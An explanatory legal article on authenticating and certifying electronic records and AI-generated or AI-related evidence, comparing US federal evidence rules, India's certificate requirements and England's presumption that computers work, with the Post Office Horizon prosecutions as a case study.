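# Authenticating and Logging AI Involvement in Legal Records

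## What a court asks of a record and where AI enters it

In the law of evidence, authentication means showing that an item, such as a contract, photograph, text message or computer log, is what the party offering it says it is. That party, called the proponent, has to make this showing before a judge or jury may rely on the item, and the opponent may contest it. Courts developed their tests for paper documents and later applied them to e-mail, databases and digital photographs. AI complicates those tests because software can now fabricate a convincing recording, carry out the analysis that a party presents as proof, or write the text that a witness signs. Companies and public bodies also keep records of what their AI systems did and how people supervised them, and a court may need those records when a system causes harm.

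### Five questions about one record

If a builder sues a customer over an unpaid bill and offers an e-mail in which the customer accepts a price of $40,000, the e-mail is authentic if it came from the customer. Rule 901(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply to trials in federal courts, requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item is "what the proponent claims it is" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2011). The drafters regarded authenticity as a branch of relevance. Their example, which the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 901 Commentary* repeats, is a telephone call that is irrelevant because nobody has identified the speaker.

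How much the proponent must prove therefore depends on what they claim the record is. Johnson (2025), in *What Authentication Requires*, argues that the rule lets the proponent choose that claim. A builder who offers a message only as "an e-mail from the customer's account" has less to prove than one who says that the customer typed it. The narrower claim also helps the builder less, since anyone with the password could have sent the message.

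A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since a given moment. If the customer accepted $14,000 and someone in the builder's office later edited the figure, the message has a genuine origin but no integrity. The starting moment matters because proof that a file has not changed since Tuesday does not show whether anyone changed it on Monday.

Reliability concerns whether the process behind a record gives correct results. An authentic record can be unreliable. Suppose the builder also offers a printout from a measuring program, which puts the floor area at 300 square metres. The printout may be exactly what the builder says it is, and unaltered, but still wrong because the program miscounts stairwells. The federal rules blur this distinction in Rule 901(b)(9), which lists evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result" among the ways to authenticate an item. *On the Potential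 Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried, who calls the provision "an odd fit" because every other example in the list authenticates a particular item, while this one describes a process.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. A neighbour's letter saying "she told me she had agreed to forty thousand" is hearsay if the builder offers it to prove the agreement. Courts distrust such statements because the opponent cannot cross-examine the person who made them. The rules, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, contain many exceptions, including one for routine business records. They also exclude a party's own statements from the definition of hearsay when the other side offers them, so the customer's e-mail survives a hearsay objection. The measuring program's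 printout is not hearsay either, because the rules define a statement as something a person asserts, and no person asserted the figure of 300.

Weight is how far the judge or jury believes the record once it is in evidence. In North Carolina, the court rules on admissibility and leaves weight and credibility to the jury, according to the UNC School of Government's *Preliminary Questions [Rule 104]*. Even if an e-mail is authentic, unaltered and admissible, a jury may conclude that the customer was joking.

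### Two standards of proof

Before a jury sees a disputed item, the judge often has to decide some fact about it, and the federal rules use two standards for this. Under the stricter one, preponderance of the evidence, the judge must find the fact more likely true than not. Under the looser one, "evidence sufficient to support a finding," the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could make that finding.

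The leading illustration of the looser standard is *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). Guy Huddleston was tried over a shipment of stolen videocassettes, and the only real dispute was whether he knew they were stolen. Prosecutors offered evidence that he had earlier tried to sell new black-and-white televisions for $28 apiece and had talked of getting several thousand more. This evidence helped their case only if the televisions were also stolen, which they could not prove directly, and a federal appeals court at first reversed the conviction for that reason. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the Supreme Court that the trial judge did not have to be persuaded that the televisions were stolen. In applying the looser standard, the judge "neither weighs credibility nor makes a finding". The jury could hear about the televisions because it could reasonably have inferred theft from the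 low price, the large quantity, the missing bill of sale and Huddleston's dealings in other stolen goods from the same supplier.

The two standards can lead to different rulings when a judge doubts the evidence. For example, a former colleague may be the only witness who identifies the defendant's voice in a recorded threat, and the judge may think she is probably mistaken. Under the looser standard, the jury still hears the recording because a reasonable juror could believe her, but under the preponderance standard, the judge excludes it.

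Courts apply the looser standard to authenticity. By default, other preliminary facts must be shown by a preponderance of the evidence under a 1987 Supreme Court decision, and since 2023 Rule 702 has stated this explicitly for the reliability of expert testimony. The U.S. Courts' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would write the default into Rule 104, with public comment open until 15 February 2027. Its explanatory note keeps authenticity among the exceptions, on the ground that the jury is as well placed as the judge to settle such facts and runs little risk of being misled. That reasoning is sensible for a signature or a familiar voice, but less convincing for a recording made to fool people who know the voice.

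### What a hash value, a signature and a timestamp can show

Three technical tools come up constantly in disputes over electronic records.

A hash value is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a different one. A police technician who copies the contents of a phone can compute the copy's hash value that day and write it down. If an expert computes it again before trial and the strings match, the copy has not changed. The comparison is reliable only if the first value is kept safe, because a person who can replace both the file and the recorded value can make any forgery match.

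A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that the file is unchanged. This differs from a typed name or a scanned handwritten signature, which anyone can paste into a document. But the check identifies only the key, not who used it, so it still succeeds if three employees share the key or a thief has it.

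To get a trusted timestamp, the owner of a file sends its hash value to an independent service, which adds the date and time to the hash and signs both together. The owner can later prove that the file existed by that moment without having shown the service its contents. The timestamp does not show how long the file had existed before then.

Hash values, signatures and timestamps help mainly with integrity, and signatures help somewhat with authenticity. None of them shows whether the contents are true. A forger can hash, sign and timestamp a fabricated recording, and every check will succeed. Engineers also link hash values into chains to protect whole logs against later edits, but this protects false entries as well as true ones.

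### Four ways AI enters a record

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, has studied AI since 2023. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), identifies two challenges: fabricated items that are hard to detect, and output that a party openly presents as the product of AI. The committee has draft rules on both but sent neither forward in May 2026. Text that AI drafts for a person to sign and records about the conduct of an AI system belong alongside these two challenges.

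Fabricated evidence makes authenticity harder to establish. In a custody dispute, for example, a father might play a voicemail in which the mother seems to threaten their child, when in fact he made it with a voice-cloning program and a few clips from her social media. The voicemail is a deepfake, an item fabricated with generative AI and passed off as genuine. The ordinary way to authenticate a voice is to call a person who knows it, and a good clone will convince that person. According to the committee's draft note, a witness with knowledge may sincerely vouch for a fake.

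It is hard to say how often this happens. Furman reports a survey of all federal trial judges in which 931 replied (a 45 percent response rate) and only 15 had met a deepfake challenge. The survey counts only challenges, so it misses fakes that nobody contested. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) recounts a federal indictment in Texas that rested on audiovisual material fabricated by a confidential informant. Nobody has established how the informant made it. Prosecutors dropped the case without explanation, and the docket contains no ruling on authenticity. Nobody mentioned the fabrication in open court until a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice.

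The same technology lets people dismiss genuine recordings as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) describes *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario decision. The court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected an unsupported claim that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

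When a party openly offers a program's analysis as evidence, the main question is whether it is reliable, because nobody disputes where it came from. Suppose a shop's camera records a thief, a facial-recognition program returns a name, and the employee who ran the search testifies to the match. The printout is authentic, but the court needs to know how often the program is wrong about similar faces in similar light, and the employee can't answer that. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) therefore treats machine learning as a problem of reliability, not authenticity. The hearsay rule doesn't help either, because its remedy is cross-examination, as Furman points out, and nobody can cross-examine a program. If an expert had relied on the match, Rule 702 would apply and the judge would have to find the method reliable. Without an expert, it is unclear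 whether Rule 702 applies, so a match may get less scrutiny when the witness presenting it doesn't understand the program.

AI-drafted text mostly raises hearsay problems. An insurance adjuster visits a flooded house and dictates a few remarks in the car. Software turns them into a two-page report, which the adjuster signs. The report includes the sentence "the basement pump had been switched off", which the adjuster neither said nor checked. The signature is real and the file is unaltered, but the hearsay exception for business records, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, requires a record made by someone with knowledge or from information that such a person supplied. No one had knowledge of the pump. Signing may count as adopting the words, and a person who adopts a statement can at least answer questions about it. But the finished report cannot show whether the adjuster read the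 sentence before signing.

In the remaining situation, AI is the subject of the record. For example, an airline lets an AI agent rebook passengers after a storm, the agent cancels several hundred valid tickets, and a stranded passenger sues. The central exhibit will be the airline's own log of what the agent did and who approved it. The hardest question is integrity, meaning whether anyone has edited or removed entries since the storm. The next hardest is whether the airline recorded the important events at all, which the five questions do not quite cover.

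### When the keeper of the record may be at fault

An oversight record, such as a log, an approval or an incident report, documents what an AI system did and how people supervised it. Unlike most business records, it is kept by a party with a stake in the dispute. A bank has no interest in the outcome when a divorcing couple argue over a bank statement, but in the airline case the defendant designed the log, stores it and can probably edit it.

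Hearsay law treats the two sides of such a case differently. If the passenger offers the log line "supervisor reviewed and approved bulk cancellation, 13:50" to show that a human let the error through, it is an employee's statement about the employee's own job, offered against the employer, and so falls outside the definition of hearsay. If the airline offers the same line to show that it supervised its agent properly, the line is hearsay and needs the business-records exception, which is not hard to meet. The airline must show that someone with knowledge made the entry at about that time, as a regular practice. Its own records custodian may establish this by testimony or by certificate (a signed statement about how the record was made). The passenger, who has never seen inside the system, must then show that the source or the method of preparation was untrustworthy. The neighbouring line,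 "agent cancelled 212 bookings, 14:02", is the system's own output and so is probably not a statement at all.

Damaging entries are thus easy to admit if they exist. Missing entries are more difficult. Under Rule 803(7), if an organisation regularly records matters of a certain kind, a party can use the absence of an entry as evidence that nothing of that kind happened. An airline whose log contains no warning from the agent may offer the log to prove that there was no warning. The passenger can defeat this by showing that the circumstances indicate a lack of trustworthiness, but the log looks the same whether a warning was deleted or never given.

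Companies have good reasons not to falsify their logs. They need accurate ones to find faults in their systems, a clean record may clear them, and tampering with evidence is a crime. But an honest airline and a dishonest one can produce the same log with the same certificate. A court cannot use hash values to tell them apart if the airline computed those values itself after the storm. If the airline obtained a timestamp from an outside service within minutes of each entry, later changes to the entry would be detectable, but the timestamps would not reveal events the airline chose not to log.

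## Certificates for electronic records in the United States and India

The airline with the disputed log could get it into evidence with a certificate from its own records custodian, without sending anyone to court. Such certificates exist because witnesses are expensive and most electronic records are authentic. The certificate is an optional substitute for a witness in the United States, but India requires one for copies of electronic records, and a party without it can lose the whole case.

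### A yacht and some unsworn e-mails

Lightning struck the yacht *Chessie* in Chesapeake Bay in May 2004. The owners and their insurer took a dispute about hull damage to an arbitrator, who valued the lightning damage at $14,100. The owners wanted $36,000 and argued in federal court that the arbitrator could decide only whether lightning had caused the damage, not the amount. The arbitration agreement was ambiguous about this, so the e-mails in which the lawyers had negotiated it were important evidence. Both sides attached their documents to their motions without sworn statements identifying them.

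In *Jack R. Lorraine and Beverly Mack v. Markel American Insurance Company* (2007), Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm of the US District Court for the District of Maryland refused both motions and let the parties try again with proper evidence. He had found no comprehensive analysis of how electronic records become admissible, so he wrote one. His opinion describes five hurdles: relevance, authenticity, hearsay, the rule that prefers originals, and the risk of unfair prejudice. Authenticity under Rule 901(a) is a low hurdle, and Grimm called the failure to clear it a "self-inflicted injury".

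Some of Grimm's advice applies directly to companies that keep logs. A party can have as much trouble authenticating its own electronic records as its opponent's, because several versions often exist and the other side may object that the party has offered the wrong one. Grimm suggested hashing the final version when it is made. He also wanted the authenticating witness to explain how the system creates, stores and preserves its records, rather than just recite the rule. He pointed to *In re Vee Vinhnee*, in which a party could not get its own business records admitted because it had not laid a proper foundation. The court approved an eleven-step checklist for computer records, though Grimm doubted that many judges would insist on all of it.

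### Three American certificates

When Grimm wrote, the main certificate for a company's electronic records was the one in Rule 902(11), which dates from 2000. The records custodian, or another qualified person, declares three things:

- someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information in it, at about the time of the event;
- the organisation kept the record in the course of a regular activity;
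- making such records was its regular practice.

These are also the main requirements of the hearsay exception for business records, so one signature can deal with both authenticity and hearsay.

The certificate cannot be used for a record that its keeper does not rely on in business. At the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning for leaking classified documents, prosecutors offered a stored copy of a WikiLeaks web page headed "Most Wanted Leaks of 2009". The copy came from the Internet Archive in San Francisco, whose software collects web pages automatically. The judge held that it was not a business record and required the Archive's custodian to testify in Maryland. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* (2016), an article in *Judicature*, uses this case to explain two further certificates, which became available on 1 December 2017.

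Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system. Gregory Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives as examples website contents, app data, and a security system's entry and exit records. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. All three certificates could be useful in the airline case.

| Rule | What the signer declares | Possible use in the airline case |
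|---|---|---|
| 902(11) | Someone with knowledge made the record at about the time, as a regular practice | The supervisor's entry approving the cancellations |
| 902(13) | The system produces accurate results, and the exhibit came from it | The automatic entry recording 212 cancelled bookings |
| 902(14) | The copy is identical to the original, normally because their hash values match | The copy of the log that the airline gives the passenger's lawyer |

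The *Judicature* article works through a civil case about whether a woman plugged a particular USB drive into her computer. Windows automatically records such connections in a register, and a forensic technician has printed the relevant entry. Under Rule 902(13), the technician writes a certificate stating that Windows regularly records these connections, that the process is accurate, and that the printout matches the register. The party offering the printout gives written notice and lets the other side inspect the printout and the certificate early enough to challenge them. If the other side does not dispute the process, the technician does not have to testify, and the judge admits the printout unless there is another valid objection.

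Under the Advisory Committee's notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2016), a certificate must contain information that would be enough to authenticate the record if the signer testified in person, so it cannot make up for weak evidence. The Committee also recognises that an opponent may need technical information or a forensic expert, which affects how much notice is fair.

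The committee justified the new rules by arguing that parties were paying for witnesses whom nobody wanted to question. It had found that electronic evidence was "rarely the subject of a legitimate authenticity dispute". That was in 2016, before cheap voice cloning, but federal judges now report few deepfake challenges, which suggests that it may still be true of most cases.

### What an American certificate leaves open

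The opponent can still raise every objection except the one the certificate resolves. In the committee's example, the plaintiff in a defamation case certifies a printout of a web page. Even if the certificate proves that the page carried the words, the defendant can argue that someone else put them there.

*United States v. Browne*, which the *Judicature* article discusses, raised the same problem with Facebook chats between a defendant and his victims. Facebook's business-records certificate could establish that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times, but not what the messages said, because Facebook does not check or rely on their content. A Rule 902(13) certificate could show that Facebook's system stores message text accurately, but not who typed it. Prosecutors tied the "Billy Button" account to the defendant through his admission to police, the testimony of victims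 who had met him, and a phone found at his home.

The opponent can also still challenge reliability. According to the committee note on Rule 902(13), even a certified spreadsheet is open to "an objection that the information produced is unreliable", because authentication "establishes only that the output came from the computer".

This is hard to reconcile with the rule, which applies to a system "that produces an accurate result" and requires the signer to certify that it does. The best reading is that the signer's word on accuracy authenticates the output but does nothing more. But the opponent then has to find any fault, perhaps in a system that only the other side can inspect.

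This is a serious weakness when the record is AI output. Furman points out that a party might offer the output directly under Rule 902(13), without an expert witness, and so avoid Rule 702's reliability test. The committee's draft Rule 707 is meant to prevent this.

Criminal defendants have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, and a certificate is a statement by a witness who does not testify in court. Federal appeals courts have nonetheless accepted certificates that only authenticate a record. The *Judicature* article warns that courts may treat a statement interpreting the data differently, so a technician explaining what the USB entry means should expect to testify.

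A party without a certificate can still authenticate a record by calling a witness or using any other method the rules allow. *Lorraine* lists several, including an agreement between the parties and a formal request that the other side admit the document is genuine. Some courts treat a document as authentic if the opponent handed it over before trial. In federal civil cases, a party that doesn't object within fourteen days of the other side's pretrial exhibit list generally loses the authenticity objection.

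### How India made the certificate compulsory

India's certificate began as an English one. Section 65B of the Indian Evidence Act, which Parliament added in 2000, reproduces most of a 1968 English provision that England has since repealed. It sets four conditions for using a printout or other copy as evidence of what a computer holds:

- the computer was in regular use for some regular activity, under the lawful control of the person carrying on that activity;
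- people regularly fed information of this kind into it in the ordinary course of that activity;
- it was working properly, or any fault did not affect the record;
- the copy reproduces that information or derives from it.

These conditions suit an office computer into which clerks type invoices better than a phone that someone pulls out to film a quarrel.

Section 65B(4) then requires a certificate that does "any" of the following: identify the record, explain how it was produced, give particulars of the device, or deal with the four conditions. In *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar versus Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal and Ors* (Nariman, 2020), the Supreme Court of India read "any" as "all". The signer must hold a responsible position in relation to the device or the activity, but need only state matters to the best of their knowledge and belief.

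The Court took fifteen years to settle whether the certificate was necessary. In 2005, in the prosecution over the attack on India's Parliament, it allowed printouts of phone records under the ordinary rules for copies, whether or not they met section 65B. The Court overruled that decision on 18 September 2014 in *Anvar v. P. K. Basheer* (Centre for Internet & Society, 2014). Anvar was contesting an election result and alleged that songs, announcements and speeches amounted to corrupt practice. He had transferred recordings of them to a computer and burned CDs, which he produced without a certificate. The Court excluded the CDs, and that part of his case failed. It added that if the authorities had seized the original discs used in the campaign, the judges could simply have played them.

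The certificate requirement in *Anvar* was hard to meet for anyone whose evidence was stored on someone else's device. A shop's customer, for example, cannot certify footage from the shop's camera, and the shop may not want to help. In *Shafhi Mohammad* (2018), two judges responded by treating section 65B as a procedural requirement that courts could relax when a party could not supply the certificate. But three judges had decided *Anvar*, and a bench of two could not overrule them, so the Court referred the conflict to a new bench of three.

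The case before that bench, *Arjun Panditrao*, shows why the 2018 judges wanted some flexibility. Arjun Khotkar won a seat in the Maharashtra state assembly by 296 votes. His opponents said that he had filed his nomination papers after the 3 p.m. deadline, and that the election office's own video showed him doing so at 3.53 p.m. They repeatedly requested a certificate for the video, but officials kept refusing or failing to reply. The Bombay High Court concluded that the officials were deliberately avoiding the request. It accepted the returning officer's testimony about the cameras as "substantial compliance" and declared the election void.

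On 14 July 2020 the Supreme Court of India held that substantial compliance with the certificate requirement is not generally enough. *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar case* (Legal Wires, 2020) reports that the Court upheld *Anvar* and overruled *Shafhi Mohammad*, so a copy without a certificate is inadmissible even if a witness can describe the system under oath. The Court softened the rule in other ways. No certificate is needed if the owner of a laptop or phone brings the device to court and testifies that it is theirs. If a party's request for a certificate is refused or ignored, the party can ask the court to order one, according to Supreme Today's summary. The official headnote adds that a judge may call for a missing certificate at any time until the trial hearing ends. The Court also invoked the maxim that the law does not compel the impossible, and excused Khotkar's opponents because they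 had done all they could to get a certificate.

That is a sensible compromise for someone who can document that their requests were refused, though making those requests still takes time and money.

### The two-part form

The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam replaced the Evidence Act on 1 July 2024, though cases already pending stay under the old law. Section 63 keeps the four conditions almost word for word, but section 63(4) now requires an expert to sign the certificate as well as the person in charge. A party must supply the certificate each time it submits the record for admission. The official text at India Code, the government's collection of statutes, sets out a standard two-part form for the certificate.

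In Part A, the party ticks the kind of device (a phone, a server, a cloud account and so on) and gives its make, model, colour and serial number. The party affirms that the device was under lawful control and working properly, or that any fault did not affect the record. It also states the record's hash value and the algorithm used, and attaches a report of the calculation.

The expert fills in Part B, which repeats the fields for the device details and the hash value. It has no question about whether the recording is genuine, whether anyone edited it before the hash was taken, or even whether the device was working, so an expert could complete it honestly and competently for a deepfake. The form also does not require the expert to be independent of the party, although *Legal Note on Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023* (Farooqui, 2025) describes the role as independent.

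Grimm objected to boilerplate and wanted a witness to explain the particular system, whereas much of Part A is boilerplate that Parliament supplies. A standard form helps litigants without lawyers, who at least know what to write, but it works less well for a company certifying the log of its own AI system. If an airline's AI agent has cancelled valid tickets by mistake, it is unclear whether the computer was "working properly". The airline can say that the logging software worked even though the agent did not, but the form has no space to explain the difference.

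The Indian certificate has a stronger legal effect than the American one. Once the conditions are met, section 63(1) makes the copy admissible without the original, as evidence of any fact in it that a witness could have proved directly. The other side can still dispute whether the copy is genuine. *Anvar* treated this as a separate question that arises after admission, when the court may take the opinion of an Examiner of Electronic Evidence, a body the government has designated for the purpose. Farooqui notes that courts rely on forensic experts because the Act has no specific provision for AI-generated material, and that Indian laboratories are still developing the capacity to detect sophisticated fakes.

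### Hashing a video and a transcript

Suppose a tenant and a landlord disagree about whether the tenant paid the rent for May. The tenant used her phone to film the landlord's agent saying, "We did not get the rent for May." On 3 June a technician copies the video, computes its SHA-256 hash value, and writes the value on the certificate. The next day the tenant transcribes the video with an AI program, and the technician hashes the resulting text file too. In November a second technician hashes both files again in court.

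SHA-256 always gives 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. The table shows only the first eight, which are invented for the example.

| File | Date of hash | Value begins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, as copied from the phone | 3 June | 9f27c1a4 | Written on the certificate |
| Video, as played in court | 12 November | 9f27c1a4 | Match |
| Video with one byte altered | 12 November | 41d807be | No match |
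| AI transcript, as first saved | 4 June | c05e6b12 | Written on the certificate |
| AI transcript, as offered in court | 12 November | c05e6b12 | Match |

Anyone can reproduce the effect of the altered byte. The SHA-256 value of a file containing only "hello" begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, it begins 185f8db3, and the rest of the value changes too. A small edit changes the value as thoroughly as a large one, so a mismatch does not show whether someone removed a confession or made an invisible change to one pixel. A mismatch can also occur without dishonesty, because many messaging apps compress videos when sending them, which changes the value even if the video looks the same.

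A match is much more informative, because two different files have a negligible chance of sharing a hash value by accident. But researchers have constructed pairs of different files that share a value under MD5 and SHA-1, two older algorithms on the Indian form. A forger who prepared both files in advance could exploit this, so a careful party will tick SHA-256.

Now suppose the program missed a word and the transcript reads, "We did get the rent for May." The tenant offers it as proof that she paid. Its hash value matches because nobody has changed the file since the program saved it. Under Rule 902(14), a technician could truthfully certify the copy. In India, the tenant could truthfully fill in Part A and an expert Part B, since the phone and the computer were both working and the hash value is correct. The certificate proves that the program produced this text, but it is no evidence that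 the agent spoke those words.

The error is easy to correct here because the landlord can ask the court to play the video. If the tenant had kept only the transcript, the hash could still confirm that the transcript was unaltered, but the court would have no recording to check it against. A party that wants a court to rely on an AI summary or transcript should therefore keep and hash the source material too.

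### The complaint about cost

Lawyers in Pune asked India's Supreme Court to strike down section 63(4) and its form as an undue hardship for ordinary litigants. They objected to the hash value in Part A, but their stronger point was about the expert who signs Part B. In *R. v. B* (2024), the Madras High Court had held that only an Examiner of Electronic Evidence, notified by the government under section 79A of the Information Technology Act, could sign it. Only a handful of bodies have that status. If the Madras court was right, someone with a threatening voice message would have to find one of them before a judge could hear a copy.

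On 22 May 2026, three judges of the Supreme Court of India rejected the challenge in *Pune Bar Association versus Union of India and Others*, holding that the requirements were neither arbitrary nor unreasonable. They compared the hash value to an electronic fingerprint and called the expert's certificate an additional layer of authenticity. They therefore found both requirements rationally connected to the law's purpose, which they thought more pressing now that AI and deepfakes have made electronic records harder to trust.

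The lawyers partly succeeded in challenging the narrow reading of "expert". The judges said the Madras court had considered only section 39(2) of the new Act, which makes a notified Examiner an expert, and had overlooked section 39(1), which covers anyone with special skill in a field. Reading the two together, they thought it possible to hold that another specialist in computer science and cyber forensics could sign Part B, if "unimpeachable material" satisfied the court of that person's expertise. They ruled that the Madras finding "shall not be treated as a binding precedent". But they declined to decide the question conclusively because they had not admitted the petition or called on the government to respond. *Supreme Court of India clarifies scope of expert certification under Section 63(4)* (2026), a client note by the law firm JSA, states that the Court "held" that other specialists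 may qualify, which is too strong, although it also states that the point remains open.

The Court answered the constitutional challenge better than the practical complaint, because a requirement can have a rational purpose and still cost more than many litigants can afford. The hash value costs almost nothing, since free software computes it in seconds. The expense is in finding and paying an expert, who gives the court a second person's confirmation of the device and the hash value. This has some value, since a dishonest party would need to deceive or recruit someone else to certify the wrong file. But the Court's appeal to deepfakes is weak support for requiring an expert, because a deepfake also has a hash value and Part B does not require the expert to check whether the file is a deepfake.

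The American approach would save much of this expense, because a witness is needed only if the other side disputes the certificate. But the opponent then has to notice any problem, object in time and perhaps hire a forensic expert, which is hard for a poor defendant facing a certified record from a large company. The Indian rule at least makes the company do some work first. For ordinary disputes between individuals, where both sides usually know whether a message is real, the American approach seems better. The case for requiring an expert at the outset is stronger when one party controls the system and the other cannot inspect it, but only if the expert has to examine how the system made the record.

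Indian litigants can avoid the expense of a certificate by producing the phone itself, if the reasoning in *Arjun Panditrao* applies to section 63. The section's wording suggests that it does, since it is nearly identical to that of the provision the case interpreted. Litigants may also be able to correct a missing or defective certificate before the trial hearing ends. Until a court decides who counts as an expert, anyone who has to rely on a copy must choose between a private specialist, who is easier to find but whose signature the other side may challenge, and a notified Examiner, who is a safer choice but harder to find because there are very few.

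## England's presumption that computers work, and the Post Office prosecutions

India's Supreme Court kept the certificate for electronic records despite complaints about the burden it imposed. England and Wales once had a comparable requirement in criminal cases, but Parliament abolished it from 2000. Criminal courts there have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Over the next fifteen years, courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices because the Post Office's faulty accounting software showed money missing from their branches.

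### Section 69 and its repeal

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a prosecutor from using a computer-produced document to prove a fact without first showing that the computer could be trusted. The same rule applied to the defence. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes the two main conditions:

- there were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement inaccurate because of improper use of the computer;
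- the computer was operating properly at all material times, or any fault did not affect the document or its accuracy.

Civil courts had applied a similar test since 1968, under the provision that India later copied. Parliament repealed the civil test in 1995 and did not replace it with a presumption, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025).

In 1995, the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, also provisionally proposed repealing section 69. The head of the Post Office's criminal law division wrote in support, calling the section "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and asking for a presumption that the machine was in working order (Post Office, 1995). According to the Law Gazette, the writer explained that the Post Office might need computerised accounts to prosecute sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting, and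 that such cases could fail because of section 69's technical requirements.

In 1997 the Commission recommended repealing section 69. De Silva (2024), in *Law relating to computer generated evidence*, lists two of its reasons: the section did not address the major causes of inaccuracy, and advances in technology were making it harder to comply with. The first criticism is fair and also applies to the Indian form, but it is at least as good a reason to improve the check as to remove it.

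The Commission also thought that a presumption would work fairly, because it expected that a defendant would need very little evidence to displace it and that courts would not convict someone who had no means of challenging the system. The Commission drew on an older rule about mechanical instruments such as breath-testing machines (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025, *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*). Software fails differently from such instruments. A stopped clock looks stopped, but an accounting program can process thousands of transactions correctly and then mishandle an unusual one without showing any error.

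According to a summary in the Solicitors Journal, the barrister Paul Marshall argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. *The Law Commission and section 69* (Christie, 2023) argues that the Commission misunderstood or misrepresented its sources. Two of the three main experts the Commission cited have confirmed that it misrepresented them.

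### How the presumption works

Section 60 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 repealed section 69 without replacing it. A presumption from the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, filled the gap. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, the court starts by assuming that the computer worked properly. If evidence suggests that it may have malfunctioned, the party offering the record must prove that it was working properly.

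In principle, a defendant only has to produce some evidence of a possible computer fault, not prove one, and the burden then moves to the prosecution. But that evidence is hard to find. A defendant who says "I didn't take the money, so the machine must have made a mistake" is asking the court to infer the fault from their innocence, which is itself in dispute.

The computer scientist Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, acknowledges that the presumption speeds up litigation and spares courts from technical arguments, although he wants a new system of regulation for computers. Most machines work most of the time, and it would be impractical to call an engineer to confirm that the clock was right for every till receipt.

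The English rule requires less of the party offering a record than the American certificates do. Rule 902(13) requires someone to sign a statement that the system produces accurate results, while under the English presumption nobody has to say anything about the system unless the other side first finds a problem. The presumption also applies without any inspection of the system, unlike the EU's presumption in favour of timestamps, which covers only those from officially supervised providers.

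### What a sub-postmaster could see

Sub-postmasters run local post office branches. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office.

Suppose Horizon shows that a branch should hold £30,000 in cash, but the sub-postmaster counts only £26,000. Theft could explain the £4,000 shortfall, but so could other causes. Horizon would show the same figure in every case, so the sub-postmaster needs other records to find out what happened.

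| Possible cause of the £4,000 gap | Records that could reveal it | Who held them |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk entered a £2,000 withdrawal as a deposit | The customer's receipt and the branch's list of transactions | Partly the sub-postmaster |
| The software counted a £4,000 deposit twice | Full transaction data and records of known errors | Fujitsu and the Post Office |
| Someone at Fujitsu changed the branch's account | Records of remote access | Fujitsu |

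The last two explanations turned out to be possible. In 2019, Mr Justice Fraser decided *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No. 6: Horizon Issues)*, a civil case brought by a large group of sub-postmasters. He found that Horizon had defects that could cause unexplained discrepancies in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in those accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

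The defects made Horizon unreliable, and remote changes threatened the integrity of its records. A hash value computed from a printout or an exported file would not have revealed either problem.

Evidence to the public inquiry into the scandal showed that the Post Office knew about errors that a sub-postmaster could not see. It did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted, the Solicitors Journal reports. English law lets private organisations bring criminal prosecutions. The Post Office did so, which made it both the alleged victim and the prosecutor, and its contractor held the technical records. Prosecutors must disclose material that undermines their case, but the defence usually cannot tell when they have not.

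Seema Misra argued that a computer problem had caused the shortfalls at her branch, but could not identify it. A jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. Lawal and colleagues write that defendants in her position have no access to the program's code or logs, lack the expertise to interpret them, and cannot afford experts who could.

The Law Gazette reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015, while the Solicitors Journal gives a figure of over 700. Mayer Brown counts only 90 convictions in the preceding eleven years. On the higher figure, the yearly rate rose six- or sevenfold. Horizon might have been exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden, or indicating thefts that had never happened. The increase deserved investigation either way, but a court trying a sub-postmaster saw only that branch's accounts.

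Courts began to overturn convictions after the 2019 judgment. Parliament quashed most of the remaining ones with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on 24 May 2024.

### Whether the presumption was to blame

The Ministry of Justice's press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) attributes the wrongful convictions to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". It adds that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court about the accuracy of its records. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the website Post Office Scandal, offers some support for this view. It says that, to the best of its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case.

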